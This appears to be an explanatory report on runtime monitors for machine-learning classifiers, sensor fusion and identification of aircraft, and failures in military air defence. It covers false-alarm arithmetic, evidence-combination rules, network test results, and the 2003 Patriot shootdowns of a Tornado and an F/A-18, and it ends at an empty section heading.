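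Combining monitors catches more errors but also rejects more good inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a program that finds the runway in synthetic images of a landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits the program was designed for. The second compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. The third compared activity inside the program's neural network with the patterns that correct detections had produced.

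The program made an error on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Together the monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also wrongly rejected 31% of all images. When the researchers added random noise to the images, the monitor of image properties caught every error, but only because it rejected nearly every image. With a medium level of frosted blur, it caught about 16% of errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

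Detectors designed for one kind of signal can do better. In *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) identified drones from their radio transmissions. They combined known code sequences in the signals of drones made by the Chinese company DJI with images of how each signal spreads over time and frequency. This improved detection of unknown signals by at least 7.5% over earlier methods on three datasets, DroneRFa, DroneRFb-DIR and RFUAV.

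### Confidence scores and statistical guarantees

Most classifiers give each label a confidence score. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 95% of the labels with a score of 0.95 are right. The usual way to calculate the scores divides a total of 1 among the known classes, so an object that belongs to none of them can still get a high score.

Another approach is to run several slightly different versions of a model and measure how much they disagree. Researchers often rate such monitors by AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a monitor of this kind on simulated robot arms. After they moved the objects that the robots had to handle,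 the monitor scored 0.961 on one set of tasks and 0.640 on another. Some hardware faults are easier to detect. In *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026), two methods scored between 0.941 and 0.991 when a car radar lost receiver channels. A high score on one kind of failure is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will detect another kind.

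Conformal prediction offers a stronger guarantee. It uses a calibration set of cases with known answers to produce a list of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. But the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same mix as the calibration set. For example, a method's list might contain the right label for 98% of hostile aircraft but only 68% of airliners. Its overall rate would be 95% if nine in ten aircraft were hostile but 71% if nine in ten were airliners, even with the same software and the same types of aircraft.

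*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the same effect. The guarantee held on ordinary test images and failed when the researchers changed the mix of classes. New calibration data can restore it, but in a war that requires recent cases with confirmed identities.

Recalculation cannot help when new conditions lie entirely outside the calibration data. No calibration-based method can then guarantee its results, according to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), and the right response is to abstain. The method may fail to abstain if the inputs look familiar but their meaning has changed. For example, if an enemy starts carrying missiles in an ordinary type of lorry, the images stay the same while the correct label changes.

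Older radar software has a similar weakness. Its designers set the false-alarm rate by assuming a statistical pattern for clutter, the unwanted echoes from sea or land. Real clutter varies from place to place and from one scan to the next. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) explains that this variation weakens control of the false-alarm rate.

### An independent monitor and a simpler mode

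An independent monitor is a small separate program that checks the main system's output and switches the system to a simpler, trusted mode when the output breaks a rule. Engineers cannot test a complex classifier on every possible input, but they can examine a short list of rules thoroughly. One rule might forbid automatic fire at anything flying at an airliner's speed and height inside a civil air corridor. If the main system proposes such a shot, the monitor blocks it and puts the battery into semi-automatic mode.

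The monitor needs its own sensor and clock, because a rule about speed is useless if the monitor and the program it checks receive the same wrong speed. Disagreement between the separate sensors can also trigger the switch. The monitor still misses any danger its rules do not cover.

The simpler mode must suit the threat, as must the response to a silent operator. In the earlier example, semi-automatic mode leaves enough time against the subsonic missile but not the supersonic one. Against the supersonic missile, the fallback must therefore stay automatic and fire at fewer targets.

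### Why most alarms are false

When failures are rare, even a monitor that catches most of them can raise mostly false alarms. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of failures and raise a false alarm in 5% of normal cases. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, then in 100,000 cases it would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 cases. Only 1.8% of its alarms would be right. An operator who vetoed an engagement at every alarm would stop about 55 sound engagements for each mistaken one. Operators who noticed this might start to ignore the alarms.

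If the monitor caught all 100 failures instead of 90, the share of its alarms that were correct would rise only from 1.8% to 2%. Cutting its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 47%. Requiring two monitors with the 5% rate to agree would raise it to about 24%, but only if their errors were independent, and the pair would catch 81 failures instead of 90.

The runway monitors' alarms would be far less reliable if failures were rare. The monitors rejected about 39% of the images that the program had handled correctly. If their error rates stayed the same but the program mishandled only one image in 1,000, about one alarm in 800 would be right.

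The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the chance of a failure in the original example from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. Alarms are more useful when failures are more common. If one case in 20 is a failure, nearly half of the alarms are right, so crews have good reason to take the same alarm more seriously during jamming or after a software change.

### What an alert must tell the operator

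In 1991, Patriot crews received a warning that was too vague to use. On 11 February the Patriot project office obtained Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Ten days later the office told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift and that new software was coming. It did not specify how long, because officials presumed, GAO found, that nobody ran a battery long enough for it to stop tracking targets. The software reached Dhahran the day after the Scud hit. It would have been better to tell crews to restart the system every few hours.

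An alert should state the fault, when it began, which tracks it affects, what the system has done about it and what the operator should do next. For example: "No IFF questions sent since 14:02. Tracks 7 and 12 not checked. Automatic fire off. Confirm by radio." The operator then knows that the missing answers from tracks 7 and 12 are not evidence that they are hostile.

Some of the requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected similarly call for notices when the automation changes mode and when a decision aid lacks enough data to make a recommendation. But too many notices would recreate the alarm problem, so an alert should interrupt the operator only if it concerns a track that the system may soon engage. The rest can go into a log.

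### When the system should stop by itself

A monitor should not be able to shut down a ship's defences if only 2% of its alarms are correct. An automatic stop makes more sense when the trigger is a simple fact that produces few false alarms, such as a failed IFF transmitter, a clock that doesn't match an outside time signal, or a weapon outside its authorised area. Directive 3000.09 already covers the last case.

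The stop should be as narrow as possible. A battery that loses its IFF can stop firing automatically at aircraft while still tracking them and defending against ballistic missiles. Stopping everything is also risky. Restarting a Patriot in 1991 took 60 to 90 seconds, about as long as the subsonic missile in the earlier example takes to reach the ship from the horizon. A crew should therefore restart only while another unit covers its sector. Mavridou and colleagues also include human authorisation for restarts after a failure.

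Designers need to settle these responses in advance. Hodge and colleagues describe a plan, made before the system enters service, that sets out the immediate action for each alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause.

### What benchmarks cannot show about combat

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on it. When Shaya blanked out the centre of every image, removing the vehicle, a network trained on what remained still scored 73.3%, against 10% for guessing, so it could often identify the vehicle from the surrounding ground alone. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more, scoring 79.2% without the vehicle. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a newer dataset, also warns that MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that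 recognition is solved. But the newer dataset has the same flaw. The score on it without the vehicle was 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing.

Tests of monitors are just as unlike combat. The runway images were synthetic, with artificial fog and blur. The drones in the radio recordings flew between 20 and 150 metres away. None of these tests included an enemy who changes tactics to defeat the monitor. A benchmark also cannot show how often failures occur in war, and the share of alarms that are correct depends on that rate.

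Military test ranges come closer but have gaps. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, recommends better copies of enemy radars and of GPS and data-link jammers, as well as equipment to record which signals were present during a test. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers could not judge how well the F-15's electronic warfare system, EPAWSS, jams enemy radars, partly because the copies of threats were poor.

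The office also has fewer people to do this work. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered its authorised civilian positions cut from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route for new weapons.

Recordings from combat can reveal faults that tests miss. The Patriot had no internal data recorder in 1991, and US commanders refused to attach external ones because they feared causing a shutdown. Israeli commanders did attach them, and their recordings revealed the drift two weeks before the Scud hit Dhahran.

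## How combining several sensors prevents errors and how it fails

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what an object is and where it is. Data from a different kind of sensor can expose misidentifications and slow drifts that are missed when a single sensor is monitored alone. Fusion prevents errors when the sensors fail for different reasons, but a shared cause of failure can make a wrong answer look more certain.

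### What each sensor adds

| Source | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance, direction and speed, at night and through cloud | Whose aircraft it is |
| Infrared sensor | Accurate direction from the object's heat, without transmitting anything | Distance, and a clear view through cloud |
| Radio-emission sensor | Direction, and often the type of radar or radio that is transmitting | Any information about an object that does not transmit |
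| IFF | Strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, if it answers | Strong evidence that a silent aircraft is hostile |
| Shared tracks | Objects beyond the unit's own horizon, and friends' reports of their own positions | Independent confirmation, if the data came from a sensor already counted |

An extra sensor helps only while it works. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an infrared pod for the US Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter, designed for use when jamming makes radar unreliable. The pod detected realistic targets at useful ranges, but crews had to restart it several times. Two software updates raised the average time between failures from 4 hours to 12, short of the required 40. If failures occur at a constant rate, a pod with a 12-hour average fails on about 15% of two-hour flights.

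Sensors that detect radio emissions face a different problem, picking out one signal among many. The US Army tested a new radar warning receiver for helicopters by flying two Apaches near Los Angeles, where the airwaves are crowded. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, plans to give its assessment only in a classified report.

### How fusion works step by step

The software first aligns the sensors in time and space by converting every measurement to the same clock and map. If two sensors' clocks differ by a second, their positions for a jet flying at 250 metres per second will differ by 250 m. A radar whose north reference is off by half a degree will misplace an aircraft 100 km away by about 870 m. Networked units can correct such errors by comparing the positions they report for objects they all track, a process called gridlocking.

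The software then matches each new detection to the existing track with the smallest d², the quantity from the track consistency test. A detection that fits no track starts a new one.

Next, the software combines the positions. It gives each measurement a weight of 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement's error, so that accurate sensors count for more. If the errors are independent, the result has this variance:

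combined variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a radar measures the distance to an aircraft 40 km away to within 20 m, but its direction only to within half a degree, or about 350 m sideways. An infrared sensor doesn't measure distance, but it measures direction ten times as accurately, to within about 35 m sideways. Together, they locate the aircraft more precisely than either could alone, to within about 20 m in distance and 35 m sideways.

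Finally, the software combines the evidence of identity.

### Combining evidence of identity

Bayes' rule updates the odds that a track is hostile by multiplying them by the strength of each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if hostile) / P(evidence if friendly)

Suppose an aircraft is initially as likely to be hostile as friendly, and its flight behaviour is ten times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. The aircraft then fails to answer IFF. If hostile aircraft never answer and a working IFF misses 2% of friendly ones, this failure is 1/0.02, or 50, times as likely from a hostile aircraft. The fused odds that the aircraft is hostile are 1 × 10 × 50, or 500 to 1, which leaves a 0.2% chance that it is friendly.

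Suppose there is a 30% chance that the IFF has failed undetected, either on the aircraft or at the unit interrogating it. The probability that a friendly aircraft doesn't reply is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.314, so silence is only about 3.2 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. The true odds that the aircraft is hostile are about 32 to 1, which leaves a 3% chance that it is friendly. The screen would understate the risk of shooting down a friend by a factor of 15, even though every sensor reading is accurate.

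An operator can better judge whether a fault explains a jet's silence by checking whether other friendly aircraft are answering. A correct answer from another jet a minute earlier shows that the unit's own equipment works, although the silent jet's transponder may still be broken. If that reduces the chance of a fault from 30% to 5%, the odds rise to about 145 to 1.

Combining sensors can also prevent a mistake when an aircraft's flight path is misleading. If 98% of friendly aircraft answer an identification query correctly and only one hostile aircraft in 1,000 can do so, a friendly aircraft is 980 times as likely as a hostile one to give a valid answer. If the odds were 10 to 1 that the aircraft was hostile, given its suspicious flight path, a valid answer changes them to 98 to 1 that it is friendly.

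All these inputs are assumptions, and multiplying them is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the aircraft's identity is known. Battle damage can violate that condition, because it can both put a friendly jet on an unexpected route home and disable its transponder.

### Common-mode failure

In a common-mode failure, one fault disables or misleads several supposedly independent sensors or checks at once. If two channels each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, the calculation changes:

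0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%

The shared cause makes a joint failure about 11 times as likely. Adding a third channel with the same weakness barely helps, since the chance that all three fail is still about 0.10%. Reducing the proportion of failures that come from the shared cause from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the chance that two channels both fail to about 0.02%. Designers therefore gain more from making two channels more independent than from adding a third.

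Several sensors can fail together if they share a power supply, clock, satellite-navigation signal or software library, or if the wrong code is loaded into every IFF set. Interference gave a Patriot crew a false missile track in 2003, and the same kind of interference can affect several radars of the same type. Faults can also coincide without a common cause, and the USS Gettysburg had both degraded data links and a faulty IFF in 2024.

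An enemy can deceive several sensors at once. This is usually harder when the sensors measure different physical properties, such as heat and radar reflection. But the benefit disappears if the software uses one sensor to decide where to point the other and then treats their readings as independent confirmation.

### Wrong matches, duplicates and repeated reports

An alignment error can attach correct data to the wrong aircraft. Suppose a friendly jet flies 400 m to the left of a hostile one, and the IFF receiver places every reply 300 m too far to the right. The friendly jet's reply then appears 300 m from its own track but only 100 m from the hostile jet's, so software that chooses the nearest track assigns the reply to the hostile jet. If both jets also fly suspiciously, the same figures as before give a 99% probability that the hostile jet is friendly and a 99.8% probability that the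 friendly jet is hostile.

Matching all reports together can prevent some of these errors. If both jets answered, the correct pairing would have a total error of 600 m and the swapped pairing 800 m, so the software would choose correctly. But the hostile jet does not answer, so there is no second report to compare.

Duplicate tracks occur when the software records two sets of detections from the same object as separate objects. One track may carry the friendly IFF reply while the other has no identity, and a crew could fire at the unidentified one. Duplicates also make a raid look larger than it is, so they can trigger an automatic mode switch, as false tracks can.

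Software can also count one report twice. If two ships pass on the same radar's assessment that flight behaviour favours "hostile" by 10 to 1, software that treats them as separate evidence calculates 100 to 1. The apparent chance of a friend drops from 9% to 1% with no new evidence. The same mistake affects position estimates. Averaging two independent measurements with 100 m errors reduces the error to 71 m, but averaging a measurement with a copy of itself leaves the error at 100 m while the software reports 71 m.

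The best way to avoid counting a report twice is to label each one with the sensor and time it came from, so that the software can discard copies. If the origin is unknown, a cautious method called covariance intersection can combine the reports without assuming they are independent. Given two measurements of the same quantity, each with a stated error of 100 m, it keeps the combined error at 100 m. This wastes information when the reports really are independent.

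### When sensors contradict each other

Dempster–Shafer theory is an alternative to Bayes' rule that lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. A sensor might put 60% on "hostile" and 40% on "hostile or friendly", which means that it cannot tell. To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their beliefs in every possible pair of answers and assigns each product to whatever the two answers have in common:

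m(A) = (sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) for all pairs whose overlap is A) / (1 − k)

Here m is the belief in an answer, and k is the total belief in pairs of answers that contradict each other. Dividing by 1 − k discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest.

Florea, Dezert and colleagues give a small example in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*. If the first sensor's beliefs are as above and another sensor puts 30% on "friendly" and leaves 70% open, the products are 0.42 for "hostile", 0.12 for "friendly" and 0.28 for "cannot tell". The remaining 0.18 is the conflict, k. Dividing each product by 0.82 gives a sensible result of 51% for "hostile", 15% for "friendly" and 34% for "cannot tell".

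The rule can fail badly under strong conflict, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out in 1979. Suppose one sensor puts 99% on "airliner" and 1% on "missile", while another puts 99% on "friendly jet" and 1% on "missile". Only "missile" gets support from both, and multiplying the two 1% values gives 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 and returns "missile" with 100% belief, even though each sensor put 99% on something nobody should shoot at. Bayes' rule gives the same result from these inputs, because each sensor gives zero probability to the other's top answer.

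Several repairs keep the conflict instead of discarding it. Applying the formulas that Florea and colleagues set out to this example gives very different results:

| Rule | Belief in "missile" | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 100% | Nothing remains |
| Yager | 0.01% | 99.99% to "could be any of the three" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.01% | 98.01% to "airliner or friendly jet", the rest to the other pairs |
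| Smets | 0.01% | 99.99% to no listed answer, since the object may be something else |
| Adaptive combination | 0.01% | Almost the same as Dubois and Prade |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.03% | Just under 50% each to "airliner" and "friendly jet" |

Dubois and Prade's rule is the most useful here, because a crew learns that the object is almost certainly one of two things it must not shoot. Yager's rule loses that information. Proportional redistribution keeps it, but an even split between two answers can look like ordinary uncertainty when one sensor is badly wrong.

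Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the fault lies in the inputs, and the example partly supports them. If each sensor leaves 2% undecided and puts 97% on its preferred answer, the rule gives only 1.3% to "missile". But if each leaves only 0.01% undecided, "missile" still gets 34%, so the result depends heavily on a small undecided share that designers have to guess. Florea and colleagues add that nobody running a real-time military system knows beforehand whether its sources will conflict, and they recommend using one of the alternative rules from the start.

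### Measuring disagreement

The conflict k is an imperfect warning signal. Two sensors that both assign 50% to "friendly" and 50% to "hostile" agree completely, yet k is 0.5. A high k can therefore mean either that the sensors contradict each other or that neither can distinguish friendly from hostile.

*Multi-Sensor Conflict Measurement and Information Fusion* (Wei, Ball and Anderson, 2018) proposes a different measure for numerical readings such as position. It turns each sensor's recent readings into an interval, the average plus or minus three standard deviations, and calculates how little the intervals overlap. If one sensor's interval is 0 to 10 and another's is 2 to 8, only the first covers 4 of the 10 units, so the conflict is 4 × ½ / 10 = 0.2. Sensors that conflict more with the others get less weight. In a test with four pairs of cameras tracking one object, where one pair had artificial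 noise or a constant error added, the fused positions were more accurate than a simple average.

The method can also give a good sensor too little weight. In the paper's worked example, four sensors cover the intervals 0–10, 2–8, 3–7 and 4–6. The narrowest interval lies inside all the others, yet it gets the lowest weight, about 22%. Weighting by accuracy, as in the formula for combining positions, would give that sensor about 71%. Wei and colleagues also warn that their measure cannot show whether the majority or the odd one out is right. Three radars with the same alignment error would outweigh one correct radar.

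### Tests of the US Army's network

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects Patriot and Sentinel radars, Patriot launchers and command posts in one network. The system merges their data into a single air picture and chooses the most effective weapon for each threat, according to the Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*.

An early user test in spring 2016 showed how fusion errors can reach operators. DOT&E found that during most of the sustained operation, workstations showed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying. Operators often struggled to identify the targets that mattered. The system could not work effectively on Link 16, and it had serious problems with duplicate tracks and with determining which unit should report each track.

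The network also created new ways to lose several sensors and weapons at once. When a relay failed, operators could no longer use the radar or launcher connected to it. Workstations froze and typically took about 13 minutes to repair, longer than the slow drone in the earlier table takes to arrive from the horizon. The whole system had a 6% chance of running for 72 hours without a failure that stopped it, while the requirement was 90%. The Army replied, in Defense News' *Army falls behind with new anti missile command system* (2017), that unexpected results are not unusual when testing leaves a controlled environment. The Army has since changed much of the hardware and software, so the 2016 figures do not describe the current network.

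There is little public evidence about the newer versions. DOT&E assessed the initial operational test in a classified report in March 2023. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, a further campaign that November could not be used to judge effectiveness because the simulation of a new radar was immature. Problems with simulated threats also delayed the start of a follow-on test until June 2025. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E wrote that some of these problems remained and that its next assessment would also be classified.

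In one live event in that test, on 2 October 2025, soldiers used IBCS to intercept two manoeuvring cruise missiles in a contested environment, according to the Army's account, *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025). This is good evidence that the network can guide interceptors to real targets. To judge the risk to friendly aircraft, the public would also need the rates of false, duplicate and wrongly identified tracks, which DOT&E's unclassified report does not give.

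The new LTAMDS radar will feed the same network and cover all directions at once. In a 2024 assessment, DOT&E found that it had low reliability and took unacceptably long to set up and move. The testers learned little about how it performs against ballistic missiles because the simulation was not valid for that purpose.

### Tests of the US Navy's network

The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares measurements from radars and identification friend or foe (IFF) systems instead of only finished tracks. According to the Department of Defense, each ship or aircraft then combines all the data itself. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995) explains that if one ship's radar stops getting updates on an aircraft, the track continues using measurements from other units. With a single radar, the software would have to estimate where the aircraft had gone without new measurements.

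In principle every unit should end up with the same picture, but this depends on aligning the units' sensors accurately. In 2013 DOT&E judged the version for the E-2D, a carrier-based radar aircraft, not operationally effective. Alignment errors seriously reduced its ability to keep tracks identical across units, and it produced far more duplicate tracks than earlier versions. The U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2015) shows that the Navy asked for extra money in its 2016 budget partly to deal with the duplicates.

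A repeat test in 2019 did not settle whether the fixes had worked. The testers failed to collect CEC data aboard the aircraft in two events, flew targets at the wrong heights and used the wrong IFF mode. DOT&E called the test inadequate, although the results suggested the Navy had corrected some of the earlier faults.

The ship versions have a better record. In 2008 DOT&E rated the ship version effective but expected tracking faults to continue until the Navy had a better way to match tracks. Early results from 2017 again suggested that the system was effective, according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*.

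The most recent test took place in March 2025 on the USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as the Gettysburg. The Chosin tracked targets in a network with a destroyer, but mechanical and electrical problems aboard cut the test short. DOT&E concluded that it had too little data to judge how well CEC works with that class's updated combat system. Maintenance also prevented planned tests on the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford. The Navy now expects to finish testing this generation of CEC in fiscal year 2028, more than twenty years after declaring it fully operational.

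The Army and Navy tests both found duplicate tracks and trouble keeping the picture consistent between units. These results support treating alignment and matching as main risks of fusion. The public reports do not count the wrong engagements that fusion caused or prevented, so they do not show how often these faults lead to a wrong engagement.

### When to show a disagreement to a person

A fusion system should show a disagreement between sensors when it could change the decision to fire and a person has time to resolve it. If a commander regards shooting down a friend as 100 times as bad as letting an attacker through, firing makes sense only if the odds that the track is hostile exceed 100 to 1. In the IFF example, the fused odds of 500 to 1 support firing but the true odds of 32 to 1 do not, so the screen should show the possible IFF fault. If shooting down a friend were only seven times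 as bad, both figures would support firing and the warning would matter less.

Software could make this check automatically. It would recalculate the odds assuming that a doubtful source may have failed, and alert the operator if the recommended action changed. It should check only sources that show signs of trouble, such as an IFF that has received no answers from any aircraft for ten minutes. Otherwise, it would raise an alert on nearly every track whose identity depends on more than one sensor. The software does not need to show the operator small differences in position, or differences that arise only because one sensor is less precise.

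An operator who has about a minute to respond, as in the earlier example of the subsonic missile, can call the pilot or ask another unit. If there are just 12 seconds, a detailed display of conflicting evidence may only slow the operator down, so the commander has to decide in advance whether the system fires or holds fire when its sensors disagree.

Like any other alert, a sensor-conflict alert should name the problem, for example "hostile flight path, no IFF answer, IFF possibly faulty", and not just give a conflict score. The display should also show the source of each matching report, because an operator who sees three ships reporting the same hostile track needs to know if all three reports come from one radar.

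## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews had far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in front of their radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that the coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries and made 41,000 flights in 30 days. In that time, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot defended. The batteries engaged all nine, and none caused damage or deaths. In two other engagements, Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

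With so many friendly flights, even a rare error could account for a large share of the missile tracks. If one flight in 10,000 had produced a false missile track, there would have been about four false tracks alongside the nine real missiles, or nearly a third of all missile tracks.

Patriot crews in this campaign were allowed to engage ballistic missiles and to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, but they had no general air-defence role. Crews shot down the Tornado under the self-defence rule and the F/A-18 under the ballistic-missile rule.

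### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair returning from Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

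According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Board of Inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, but that several other checks could have protected the Tornado.

| Check | What went wrong | Could it have stopped the shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them | Probably, if they had covered only the known Iraqi threat |
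| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not answer | Yes |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery did not have the codes loaded | Only if the Tornado could still answer in this mode |
| Wider air picture | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery | Probably |
| Waiting | The Army had trained crews to react quickly and engage early | Probably, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change |
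| Return route | Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions and likely arcs of fire | Possibly |

The missing Mode 1 codes may have made no difference. The Board thought a power failure was the most likely reason the Tornado's transponder did not respond, and a transponder without power cannot reply in any mode. The wider air picture and a short wait before firing were better safeguards because neither depended on the transponder.

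The Tornado's crew had no sign of the fault. Ground staff had tested the IFF before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any interrogation during the mission, and learned that some power failures might not show in the cockpit. Crews had a procedure for returning without IFF, but could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command therefore asked for a cockpit warning for every type of failure and an IFF test with a control authority after every take-off. The test would have caught the Tornado's fault if it was already present by then.

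Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had. The Board put the time to decide at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but this runs from the classification to the Tornado's destruction and so includes the interceptor's flight. The Board's figure is probably the best for the decision itself, because its investigators had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The operator in the earlier example, who needs 30 seconds to assess a track, could do so within a minute and perhaps also ask the neighbouring battery, but could do neither in 10 seconds.

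US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's transponder. Its investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board also counted the transponder among the causes, but five of its eight contributory factors concerned Patriot, including the self-defence rule that the crew had correctly followed.

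### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

A few days later, a Patriot radar near Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the Patriot for an enemy and fired an anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar's antenna but hurt nobody. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dates this to 25 March, while Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* dates it to 24 March.

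The Air Force insisted that the pilot did not know the radar was American. Another pilot complained that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis" and said they now had one fewer radar to do it with.

The incident is also relevant to the self-defence rule, because it shows that holding fire against an anti-radiation missile does not always lead to deaths. A real one hit a Patriot battery and killed nobody, whereas the earlier shot at a supposed one had killed two people. However, this is a single case, and a battery without a radar cannot protect anyone from ballistic missiles.

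### The false missile and the F/A-18

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what followed, based on a summary that Central Command released 20 months later. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command post, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. A Patriot missile then hit one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

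There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a ghost track, the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. If that happened here, both batteries' reports had the same cause, so the second did not independently confirm the first.

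According to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), ghost tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, and soldiers had only malfunctioning mobile phones to ask other batteries whether a target was real. That account draws on reporting by Robert Riggs of the Dallas television station KTVT. In *Blue On Blue* (2004), Riggs asked whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system had contributed to White's death. At the time, the Army was uniformly praising the system's performance.

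Interference had also caused false targets in the 1991 Gulf War. Its sources included radar aircraft, jamming pods, airport radars and test equipment, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Software changes and makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars eventually solved the problem. Early in that war the batteries fired automatically, but units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

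### How a second look became an order to fire

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders in 2003 also wanted a person to look at a track before the system fired. But they chose a different safeguard, leaving the batteries in automatic mode and putting the launchers on standby. From Hawley's account, the second shootdown then ran as follows:

1. The false track appeared, and the system classified it as a ballistic missile.
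2. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but their launchers were on standby, so nothing fired.
3. The tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare.
4. The crews obeyed. This reconnected the launchers to the fire-control computer, as Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* explains, and the computer was still in automatic mode.
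5. The first available launcher fired.
6. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

Standby had prevented a launch without cancelling the computer's decision to launch. The safeguard worked only until somebody readied the launchers, as a crew would do on seeing a threat. In semi-automatic mode, readying a launcher and approving a shot are separate actions. Here, readying the launchers also approved the shot, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Asking which mode the batteries were in, or switching them to semi-automatic mode first, could have prevented the shot.

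According to Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reported it, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, but Hawley writes that the director did not intend to fire. Both accounts can be right if the investigators counted the order to ready the launchers as an order to launch, since it resulted in the launch.

None of these accounts gives the time available. Bertuccelli roughly estimates that an Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes and that a Patriot crew needed 50 to 100 seconds from detection to launch. A crew could use some of that time to question a track, but only if it knew the decision was still open.

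The Army later replaced the improvised safeguard with a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like standby, Weapon Safe prevents automatic launches, but the system can fire only after the operator explicitly consents to engaging a track.

### Whether the director should have stopped the missile

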